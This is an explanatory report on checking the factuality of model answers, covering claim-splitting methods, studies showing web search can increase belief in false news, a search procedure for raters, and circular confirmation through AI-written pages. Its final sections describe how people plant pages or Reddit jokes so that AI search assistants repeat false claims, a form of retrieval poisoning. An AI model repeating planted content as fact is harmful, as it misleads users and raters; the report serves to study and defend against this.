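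One of the worked examples that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT to copy wrongly drops "back-up" when splitting a similar sentence about Collins. One of the resulting claims is that he was the command module pilot for Gemini 7, a mission he never flew. A rater would rightly mark this claim false, and the answer would lose credit for a claim it didn't contain.

Splitting an answer can also hide an error. If an answer falsely states that Collins flew Gemini 7 and the splitter produces "Collins was a pilot" and "Collins worked on Gemini 7", the rater will confirm both. To guard against this, FActScore instructs annotators to read each claim together with its original sentence. In its example, an answer states that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at Sorbonne University. The claim that she was at the university counts as supported only if she was there when she won. Raters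 should therefore see the original sentences alongside the claims.

Replacing pronouns and other vague references with names makes some claims checkable but can introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues point to "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film. A model can rewrite the claim to include the title, but it may insert the wrong one. It could also expand "Collins", meaning the astronaut, into Michael Collins the Irish revolutionary, who died in 1922, and a rater would then reject every claim about spaceflight.

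The risk varies between splitting methods. *VetScore* (2026), which presents an evaluator for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits that found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a statement partly unsplit, two contained an unresolved reference and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these splits barely changed the scores. This is reassuring about averages, but a slight change in meaning could still hide an error in an answer if it affects the one claim that contains the error.

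### Extracting only what someone could check

FActScore turns everything in a text into claims. This works for biographies, but most answers also contain advice, examples and opinions. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows how such text is split by SAFE, a later evaluator that kept FActScore's splitting prompt. The resulting claims include "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". One sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena yielded four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world.

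Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each describes a single event or state and keeps the times, places and other details that identify it. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns while splitting the sentence into claims. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. But the comparison favoured VeriScore because annotators had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, not the one that would catch the most errors.

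In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured what each method leaves out, using 396 long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared VeriScore, SAFE and another method called DnD with their own, Claimify. Claimify first removes the parts of a sentence that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding text before splitting the sentence. It puts anything it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a rater can see what the answer didn't state outright.

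| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Captured details that are checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

VeriScore produces clean claims but leaves out 44% of the details a rater could check. If an answer contains three false details and each is as likely to be captured as any other, all three reach the rater only 18% of the time ($0.561^3$), compared with 67% for Claimify. DnD captures the most details, but it produces nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore, and about one in nine of them does not follow from the answer. A developer paying by the claim would probably do best with something like Claimify.

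Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the winning method and the test, and GPT-4o did most of the judging, but they reviewed samples by hand and agreed with 97% of its verdicts on which details a method had captured. When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. For human raters, it would be better to pass the sentence on with a note that it is ambiguous, because vague wording may be hiding an error.

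Their most useful experiment for this subject tested whether missing context changes the verdict. Suppose an answer says that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric cars, and a splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then show that he opposed regulating something else, and the rater rejects the original claim even though the evidence doesn't contradict it. Missing context can also lead a rater to accept a claim wrongly. If the splitter cuts "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy, the rater may find support for it on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

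To measure this, they wrote a fuller version of each claim with all its context and searched for evidence on both. With Google, the pages found for 14% to 17% of claims, depending on the splitting method, supported the short version but not the full one. In about half of these cases, a search on the full version found support, so the verdict on the short claim was right even though it rested on a page that didn't support the full claim. In the rest, between 6.5% and 7.4% of all claims, that search found no support. GPT-4o rather than human raters gave these verdicts, and a more detailed claim is harder to confirm. But a rater who searched for the short claim would see the same pages. Careless splitting can therefore lead raters to confirm unsupported statements even when they search carefully and read the evidence correctly.

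Researchers still use VeriScore despite its gaps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster version with much the same definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

### How finely to split

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until it yields "California exists". They left fineness out of their criteria because earlier studies had found that finer claims don't reliably improve fact-checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise cites several studies in which the gain depended on the length of the text and the strength of the checking model.

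*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims improved the final verdicts when the evidence matched each part and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. When the evidence was general or the verdicts on the parts were noisy, splitting made no difference to the final verdicts or made them worse. The dataset consists of real-world claims that people had split into parts, with evidence gathered for each part. In it, 20% of the whole claims were false but only 8% of the parts were, so a false claim presumably tends to have mostly true parts.

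Splitting too coarsely also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies a recurring error in which a statement with several parts was left whole and the checker accepted it on evidence for only some of them. A sensible rule for raters is to split a statement wherever its two parts would need different evidence. Under this rule, Collins's selection by NASA and his Gemini 10 flight are separate claims, while "Longwood House is a place" is not listed as a claim.

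### True claims that make a false paragraph

Even if an answer is split perfectly, checking each claim separately can't reveal an error in how the claims are combined. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. One Dick Hanley, a swimmer, was born in 1936, and another, an American football coach, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it combines two men into one who never existed.

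Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to more than one person, gave several models Wikipedia passages that could be about any of the people with a given name, and asked for a biography. Under their new scoring rule, annotators grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matched each group to the real person it fit best, and checked the whole group against that person's page alone. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models under both the old and new rules.

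| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8 | 78.4 |

Llama 2 scores higher than Tulu 2 when each claim is checked on its own, but lower when the claims must all be about the same person. Llama 2 often copied sentences straight from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, but it was worse at telling the people apart. The researchers chose names likely to produce answers that mix up different people, so these figures don't show how often ordinary answers do this.

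Search makes this kind of error harder to catch. A rater who looks up "Dick Hanley 1936" and then "Dick Hanley 1970" finds a reliable page each time and confirms both claims, though the pages may be about different people. An easy fix is for the rater to check all the claims about one person against evidence about that same person.

Raters can also miss false reasoning when a sentence is split into separate facts. Chiang and Lee give an absurd example, in which Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. In a more realistic example from Song and colleagues, Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a great martial artist. A rater can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one strengthened the other. But if the splitter keeps the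 full sentence as a claim, the rater may find no page that addresses the connection. Annotators in Song and colleagues' study used search results to judge 320 VeriScore claims, and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't connect its parts.

The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents test texts, based on summaries of books and television episodes, in which each claim is correct but the story as a whole is distorted. Raters could catch some of these cases if the splitter listed the links expressed by words such as "because", "after" and "led to" as separate claims, and if raters finished each paragraph by judging whether it gives a true picture overall.

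### Missing facts and trivial ones

A list of claims covers only what the answer says, so checking it can miss important omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but never how she regained it and became queen. Its claims score well even though the gap leaves the reader puzzled. Min and colleagues do tell annotators to mark a claim Not-supported when an omission distorts it, as when an answer states that Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but never adds that they remarried. But Mary's biography has no particular claim that annotators could mark for leaving out her return to the succession. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes also drawing up a list of facts from outside sources, weighting them by relevance and prominence, and measuring how many the answer includes.

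Weighting all claims equally is a problem even when nothing is missing. In an answer with 35 claims, a single error lowers the score from 100% to 97%, whether it is a wrong drug dose or the wrong year for a conference. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested existing measures on answers with errors in key information and found that the measures barely distinguished answers of drastically different quality. Measures that focus on key information did moderately better.

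Trivial claims dilute the score further. Another worked example for InstructGPT splits a sentence about a music producer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift into ten claims, including, for each singer, the claim that he or she is an artist. If a model had invented the three collaborations, those three claims would still be true. A human annotator can mark them Irrelevant because they depend on a false statement, but the automatic version can only label claims "true" or "false" and may well count all three as true.

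Weights would help if someone could set them sensibly. *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects answers to the same question from several models and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of the answers. This penalises mistakes about well-known facts, but a warning about a rare drug interaction might appear in only one answer and get the lowest weight. *All Claims Are Equal* instead has a language model rank the claims by importance, but concedes that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. A rougher method may be enough for human raters. Before searching, they could mark the few claims that would do the most harm if false, and check those first.

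## Searching for evidence without confirming the claim

Once an answer has been split into claims, the obvious way to look each one up is to type it into a search engine. This can lead an honest rater to accept a false claim, because the wrong detail becomes part of the query. Search engines rank pages by relevance to the query, so pages that share its wording tend to come first, and a rater with thirty more claims to check stops at the first page that seems to match. If the topic has few good pages, poor ones fill the results.

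A rater checking the false claim that the Forth Bridge opened in 1887 might paste in "The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened in 1887." That searches for pages containing the year, and plenty of accurate pages do, because the bridge was still under construction in 1887 and Scotland's other great railway bridge, over the Tay, opened that year. An accurate page on Scottish railways could easily mention the Forth Bridge in one line and "opened in 1887" in the next, and a hurried rater could take that as confirmation. A rater who instead searches "When did the Forth Bridge open?" gets pages that give the opening year, whatever it is. Most give 1890, so the rater rejects the claim.

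Because the bridge is famous, the results for the pasted query would probably also include 1890. For obscure claims, even the open question may not help. If the only page about the first stationmaster's bees is one enthusiast's blog, both kinds of query lead to it.

### Five experiments on false news

Schools, governments and social media companies commonly advise people to check suspicious news by searching for it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites across the political spectrum. Participants in the United States read the articles on the original websites and judged whether each one's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. They also scored the claim from 1 to 7. Professional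 fact-checkers, usually five per article, judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was the reference label.

The researchers encouraged some participants to search before giving a verdict. They asked these participants to use a keyword search to find evidence from someone other than the article's author, and to report their keywords and the link to their best evidence. Participants who found nothing from a source they trusted were told to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". This instruction looks risky, but the researchers found similar effects in an extra experiment with different instructions.

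| Study | Timing | People and false articles | Comparison | Rise in the probability of rating a false article as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 2 days of publication | 1,748 people, 13 articles | One group with encouragement to search, one without | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | Within 2 days | 1,010 people, 33 articles | The same people before and after | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 3 to 5 months later | 982 people, the articles from study 2 | The same people before and after | 6.6 points |
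| 4 | Within 3 days, COVID-19 only | 386 people, 13 articles | The same people before and after | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Within 3 days | 1,072 people, 17 articles | Two groups, one using Google | 10.7 points |

All five increases are statistically significant. In Study 2, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true corrected themselves.

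The survey firm Qualtrics recruited participants for the first four studies. The fifth used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and accepted only those with a success rate above 95%. Participants in the search group had to install a browser plug-in that let the researchers see what they typed, the top ten Google results for each search, and the pages they visited.

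### The 19% figure and what it leaves out

Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reported that people encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. That figure is correct for study 1, but it is a relative increase. The absolute increase was 5.7 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that participants rated false articles as true about 30% of the time without encouragement to search and about 36% of the time with it. The relative increases in studies 2 to 4 were 22%, 18% and 20%, and the summary by Aslett and colleagues on their research centre's website gives "approximately 20 percent". On the seven-point scale, the increase in study 1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

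Search also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. The gains were much larger for articles from low-quality sites, which readers had more reason to doubt, than for articles from mainstream sites.

A developer who measures only overall agreement with the reference labels could conclude that search helped even when raters caught fewer false claims. Suppose a rater's verdicts on an answer with 32 true claims and 3 false ones shifted by the same amounts as in study 1. The rater would correctly accept about 2.3 more of the true claims ($32 \times 0.072$) and wrongly accept about 0.17 more of the false ones ($3 \times 0.057$), so overall agreement would improve.

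The browsing data from study 5 suggest that the extra false beliefs came from unreliable sites in the search results. Aslett and colleagues scored the results with NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites below 60 as unreliable. Of the people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Participants were more likely than the control group to believe a false article when at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites, but not when all of their top ten results came from sites scoring above 85.

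But such participants were no less likely to believe it. Good results seem to have prevented the harm without helping people recognise the article as false. Neither comparison proves that the results caused the beliefs, because results depend on what people type, and someone who already half believes an article may use search terms that return more like it.

Study 5, which found the largest effect, also has a dropout problem that makes its groups the hardest to compare. 62% of those who entered the search group left before the end, compared with 20% of the control group. The researchers blame the plug-in, which switched off if people didn't wait five seconds on each results page. Those who finished were similar in age, income and other measured traits, but they may have differed in patience or in how they searched.

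### What people typed

About 9% of the queries in study 5 were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this gap arises because searching for a headline finds the article it came from. When the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with higher digital literacy were less likely to paste the headline or address.

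One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries containing "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable news sites had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it brought up the sites that did. Researchers call this a *data void*, a topic or search term for which a search engine has few credible pages to return. Low-quality publishers can create one by repeating a distinctive phrase and encouraging readers to search for it. They also copy each other's stories, so a rater may find five pages that agree because four copied the fifth. Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories never get one.

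*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 queries from study 5 that people had used to check misleading articles. Participants who ended up believing the article used queries that shared many words with its headline throughout the session. Among those who recognised it as misleading, the overlap started lower and fell with each new query. This second group also searched slightly more, averaging 1.82 queries compared with 1.53. These are correlations, and existing doubt may have influenced the queries, since a reader who already suspects that "engineered famine" is nonsense has a reason to leave out "engineered".

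Assigning the query at random removes this problem, as Leung and Urminsky (2025) did in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In six experiments, a total of 1,658 people each googled one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then gave an opinion. The other topics included caffeine, gas prices and crime rates. On every topic, opinions moved in the direction of the assigned phrase, and the two groups ended up between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations apart. To check that the phrase itself wasn't responsible, the researchers showed 251 people identical results for caffeine but told them that different queries had produced them, and found no difference in opinions.

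People choose such one-sided queries for themselves, though not always. When Leung and Urminsky asked participants to write a search term on an assigned topic, the terms tended to lean toward what participants already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In a similar experiment where participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, yet only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed. The other participants showed almost the same pattern, so a rater can bias a search without meaning to.

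Searching with a chatbot doesn't avoid this. For four topics, the researchers replaced Google results with ChatGPT's replies to the same opposite phrases. On three of them, the groups still ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies acknowledged the other side.

These topics are harder to settle than a date. Someone who searches for the benefits of nuclear energy finds true statements about its benefits and can form a one-sided opinion without accepting anything false. The experiments show that query wording changes what people believe, but they don't show how often the wording would lead a rater to accept a wrong date.

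### Replications and contrary results

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* supports the main result, using a similar real-time method. In its preregistered experiments, encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news. Giving people information about an article's source, or the full article instead of just the headline and opening, did help them tell the two apart.

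Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023) offer a partial comparison in *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*. They asked students in Italy and Switzerland to judge three true headlines and three false ones before and after searching, and analysed the 183 who searched for at least one. The true headlines were strange enough that most students disbelieved them at first. After searching, the share of correct judgements rose from 19% to 88% on the true headlines and fell from 96% to 80% on the false ones. Ratings of the false headlines did not change significantly when tested together, but they dropped significantly for the claim that coconut oil works against COVID-19. Because students started at 96% correct on the false headlines, their scores could fall much further than they could rise. The study also had no control group that rated the headlines twice without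 searching.

Other researchers have found that search helps. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the web, and the average content score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But the viewers already doubted the videos, and sceptical people may search for reasons to reject a claim.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) provides the most relevant contrary result for raters. Liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged 374 news-like articles, and those who did their own research first agreed more closely with professional journalists than those who only read each article. Some of the articles came from the collection that Aslett's group had assembled, so a different choice of articles can't fully explain the conflicting results. The crowdworkers rated the articles weeks to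 months after publication, when better coverage may have appeared, but search still increased false beliefs in study 3 by Aslett's group, which also took place months later. The workers who accepted the longer research task may also have been more careful, which would favour search in the comparison. None of these explanations settles why the results differ.

### Would a false date in a biography have the same effect?

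None of these experiments asked people to check a model's answer, and the participants were not trained raters. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect when the false claim is a date that a model made up. A false news article has a publisher and often other sites that repeat it. A made-up date usually has neither, so a search may find nothing or find the correct date. A birth year also leaves less room for interpretation than the central claim of a political article. This difference probably matters, because Aslett and colleagues found a weaker search effect on articles that fact-checkers agreed were false. The fact-checkers' overall agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their verdict, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant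 in two of four studies.

However, models also repeat mistakes that are already on the web, as GopherCite did on TruthfulQA. A rater who pastes one of these claims into a search engine will easily find pages that agree with it, some of which AI systems may have written. Models also make things up most often on topics with few good pages, as ChatGPT did in biographies of little-known people.

Paid raters may not search much better than these participants. The effect was largest among Mechanical Turk workers with good records, who probably resemble crowd raters more than a general survey sample does. Raters also know that most claims in a good answer are true, so a quick match feels sufficient.

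A rater who searches should catch more made-up dates in the lives of famous people than one who relies on memory. Search is more likely to lead a rater to confirm a false claim when the person is obscure or many pages repeat the error, so a single average is unlikely to describe its effect across all these cases.

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar page

Professional fact-checkers search heavily, so searching itself can't be the problem. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* draws on work by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and judge it by features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon left the site, opened new tabs to find out who ran it, and reached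 better conclusions in less time. Educators call this method *lateral reading* and have taught it to students in 75-minute sessions, so it would fit into a rater's training.

Nieman Lab points out that the results of Aslett and colleagues call into question the media-literacy advice to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking. But someone who pastes a headline into a search engine is looking for other pages that repeat it, while a fact-checker looks for information about the page's owner. If a tourist site dates the Forth Bridge to 1887, a rater would search for the company behind the site, notice that it sells coach tours, and then look for the date from the railway's owner or a museum. Aslett and colleagues think this approach, called lateral reading, is promising and needs more testing.

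### A search procedure for raters

Telling people to search well may achieve little. Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 people one recent misleading article each and a search page, which showed most of them one of four tips. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Without a tip, 60% of participants recognised the article as misleading. The researchers had not planned to test whether the tips improved people's verdicts, so any differences between the groups' verdicts are only suggestive. Leung and Urminsky likewise found that prompting people to correct for a narrow search had limited benefit, while changing the search engine to return broader results helped them update their beliefs. Leung warns in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* that broader results could also expose people to more inaccurate content.

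A developer should therefore build as much of the procedure as possible into the rating tool. The full procedure will often take longer than the 2.4 minutes per sentence that Jain and colleagues measured, so it makes sense to reserve it for claims that would do real harm if false.

1. Search for the open question behind the claim, without the detail under test. For the bridge, this means asking when it opened and leaving out 1887. The randomised experiments by Leung and Urminsky are good evidence that query wording affects beliefs, though they concern opinions more than dates. A tip to use one's own words did not help in the study by Elsweiler and colleagues, where 55% of those who saw it recognised the misleading article. The tool could write the question itself and put it in the search box.

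2. Write down the answer before looking at the claim again. There is no experimental evidence for this step. It should make it harder to read "1890" and "1887" as close enough, or to stop at a page merely because the claimed year appears on it.

3. Read the whole first page of results before opening anything. The evidence is weak but encouraging. Of the people who saw this tip, 78% recognised the misleading article, but with about 40 people in an average group, the 18-point gain could be chance. Elsweiler and colleagues also had Llama 3 write queries about false articles and found that sites lower on the first page tended to have slightly better NewsGuard scores than those at the top.

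4. Leave an unfamiliar page to find out who runs it. Fact-checkers work this way, and the experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that source information improved people's judgements of news. Nobody in these studies tested the step on claims from model answers.

5. Search again in different words, and for a disputed claim search for the opposite answer too. The evidence is mixed. People who recognised misleading articles had made more queries, but only 51% of those whom a tip encouraged to make several queries got the verdict right. The case for searching the opposite answer rests indirectly on the benefit of broader results.

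6. Check that the sentence which seems to confirm the claim is about the same person, thing and event. Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison of short and full claims shows that the risk is real, but there is no evidence on how much reminding raters to check this would help.

7. If no trustworthy page settles the claim, choose the label for finding no evidence. This step also lacks direct evidence. The alternative is to do what the participants in Aslett's experiments did when they found nothing they trusted, and base the verdict on a source they didn't.

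## Checking whether sources are independent of AI-written text

A rater can follow every step of that search procedure and still accept a false claim, because a language model may have written the page that confirms it. The stationmaster's bees show how this could happen.

1. A user asks a chatbot about the Forth Bridge, and the chatbot invents the detail that the first stationmaster kept bees.
2. The user pastes the answer into a travel blog without checking it.
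3. A search engine indexes the blog. Hardly any other page mentions the stationmaster, so the blog comes near the top of the results.
4. A newer model repeats the detail, either because its training data included the blog or because it found the blog in a search.
5. A rater checks the newer model's answer, finds the blog and marks the claim as supported.
6. The developer trains on that verdict, which makes the model slightly more likely to mention the bees again.

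This is *circular confirmation*, in which a rater accepts a model's claim because of a page derived from a model's output. Even a careful rater could do this, because the blog is about the right bridge, states the claim clearly, and doesn't reveal where the detail came from. An automatic evaluator that searches the web could easily accept the claim too.

Circular sourcing existed before chatbots. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes cases that Dalby documented in 2009, in which someone added an invented fact to Wikipedia, news media repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited the news media as its source. Language models make invented facts much easier to produce and publish.

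### How much an agreeing page should count

The damage is easiest to see in odds. Suppose a rater starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a claim is true. Each page the rater finds then changes the odds according to how much more likely the page is to agree with the claim if it is true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{page agrees if the claim is true})}{P(\text{page agrees if the claim is false})}.$$

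Let an ordinary, independently written page be four times as likely to agree if the claim is true.

| What the rater finds | Calculation | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages written independently | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one independent page | 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One page copied from the model's own error | 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

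The second and third copies add no evidence because they would match the first whether or not the claim was true. Neither does the page copied from the model, which would mention the bees even if the stationmaster had never owned a hive.

In practice the rater rarely knows which kind of page this is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the page copies the model, in which case it is certain to agree. Otherwise it is independent, and it agrees 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The odds then rise by a factor of

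$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.82}{0.28} \approx 2.9,$$

which is less than 4 but still useful. Now take an obscure detail that independent pages seldom mention. Say they include it 4% of the time if it is true and 1% if it is false. The ratio between those is still four, but the same 10% chance of copying gives

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.04}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.136}{0.109} \approx 1.2.$$

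Finding the page now gives the rater almost no evidence that the detail is true, because any page that mentions it is probably a copy. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. A modest amount of copied text makes the evidence about the bridge's stationmaster nearly useless, even though it has little effect on the evidence about the opening year.

### A paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

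The best-documented case of copied output involves Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In July 2023 Daniel Griffin, who had recently finished a PhD on web search at Berkeley, posted two chatbots' replies on his blog to show how chatbots invent things. Both replies credited Shannon with a 1948 paper, "A Short History of Searching", that he never wrote. Sims reports in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that Griffin added a disclaimer saying the information was untrue.

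Microsoft's Bing repeated the story despite the disclaimer. When Knight (2023), writing in a Wired newsletter, asked Bing about Shannon, it called the paper "a seminal work in the field of computer science" and cited text that the two chatbots, Inflection AI's Pi and Anthropic's Claude, had made up. According to Sims, Google's Bard repeated the story too, and neither company's results showed that the sources were chatbot output. Griffin noticed the problem at the end of September and posted that his links seemed to have "poisoned" Bing.

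This paper doesn't exist, but a rater checking whether Shannon wrote it could have counted Pi's description, Claude's description and Bing's answer as three independent sources, and moved from even odds to 64 to 1 that he did. Bing's answer was a copy of the two descriptions, and both came from one person's test of what chatbots would invent.

This case was easy to catch because anyone who opened Griffin's blog could read the warning, but most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a web page don't add one. Searching for the open question of what Shannon published in 1948 would also have helped, because it leads to his famous paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". Microsoft corrected the answer. Sims reports Microsoft's theory that such errors are more likely on subjects people have written little about online, which fits the calculation for obscure details.

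### Summaries above the search results

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the list of links, and a rater in a hurry may read nothing else. The summary isn't a source, so a rater who reads it and then opens the one page it cites may feel they have found two pieces of evidence when they have found one.

Sometimes a summary comes at the end of a long chain of sources. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced Bing's false statement that Google had shut down Bard to a joke making the same claim on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A user asked Bard when it would shut down, and Bard replied that it already had, citing the joke. The user tweeted the reply, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article. Someone also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Bing was giving the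 correct answer before The Verge had finished its story.

The tweet and the article exist because of the comment, so what look like three sources are not independent. Screening out AI-written pages isn't enough to prevent this kind of error, because the article may have been a human journalist's accurate report of Bard's reply, which Bing then turned into a statement about Bard itself.

Simpler mistakes happen when a summary takes a joke literally. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview summary feature presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc describes asking Perplexity for news about search engines and reading about a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that never took place. The writer followed Google's updates closely enough to know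 this at once, but a rater without that knowledge would have seen a plausible name, a month and a list of what the update emphasised.

These are only the errors that somebody happened to notice, so they don't give an error rate. The rates in *Retrieved but Not Read* don't give one either, because they count citations that fail to support the answer. In circular confirmation, the cited page does support the answer, but the way the page came to exist makes it unreliable as confirmation. A developer could estimate the missing rate by having staff trace the origins of a random sample of pages that raters cited.

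The simplest precaution for human raters is to hide AI-written search summaries in the rating tool, or to accept a verdict only if the rater names a page they opened.

### When different models make the same error

Pi and Claude came from different companies, yet both described the same nonexistent paper. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, partly because developers train models on much of the same text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that developers use filtered text from one archive, Common Crawl, to train the most widely used language models.

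Suppose a second chatbot agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims in general. For claims in general, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. But the rater is checking a claim that another model has already made, and if that claim is false, it may be a mistake that models tend to share. If the second chatbot repeats 60% of such mistakes, its agreement multiplies the odds by only $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$.

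Checking for independence matters because raters can consult a chatbot instead of searching. OpenAI, for example, dismissed contractors for using AI. The verdict then looks like a human check but comes from a model, possibly the same one that wrote the answer. It is hard to establish how common this is because raters who do it have a reason to hide it.

Students who write for Wikipedia are a rough comparison for raters. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, tells them never to paste chatbot text into an article, monitors their edits with an AI detector called Pangram and emails those it flags. Its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of their contributions had fallen from its peak in spring 2025 but was still just above 10%. Raters might follow such a rule more often because they can lose their jobs, or less often because they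 are paid to work quickly. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in rating than in writing, since a detector can't tell whether someone asked a chatbot before clicking "accurate".

A rater who uses a chatbot to find a page and then reads the page still has real evidence, and many of the students found chatbots helpful for locating reliable sources. When a detector flags a student's text, Wiki Education asks the student to quote the paragraph behind each claim. A rating tool could similarly ask raters for the web address and the sentence that confirms the claim. A rater who had asked only a chatbot would have no such sentence to paste. This wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but a supervisor could check a sample in seconds.

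### Pages planted on purpose

Someone who wants people to find a claim will publish it whether or not it is true, so a planted page is no better as evidence than a copied one. Planted pages can also be quick to make. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. No other page contradicted it because nobody else had written about the subject.

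In 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search assistant falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies in a case connected to Vice President JD Vance, and it cited Reddit. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* links the answer to a joke on r/poisonai that Vance had died of rabies. Members of that Reddit group, which has about 45,000 subscribers, post absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. DuckDuckGo's assistant no longer gives this answer.

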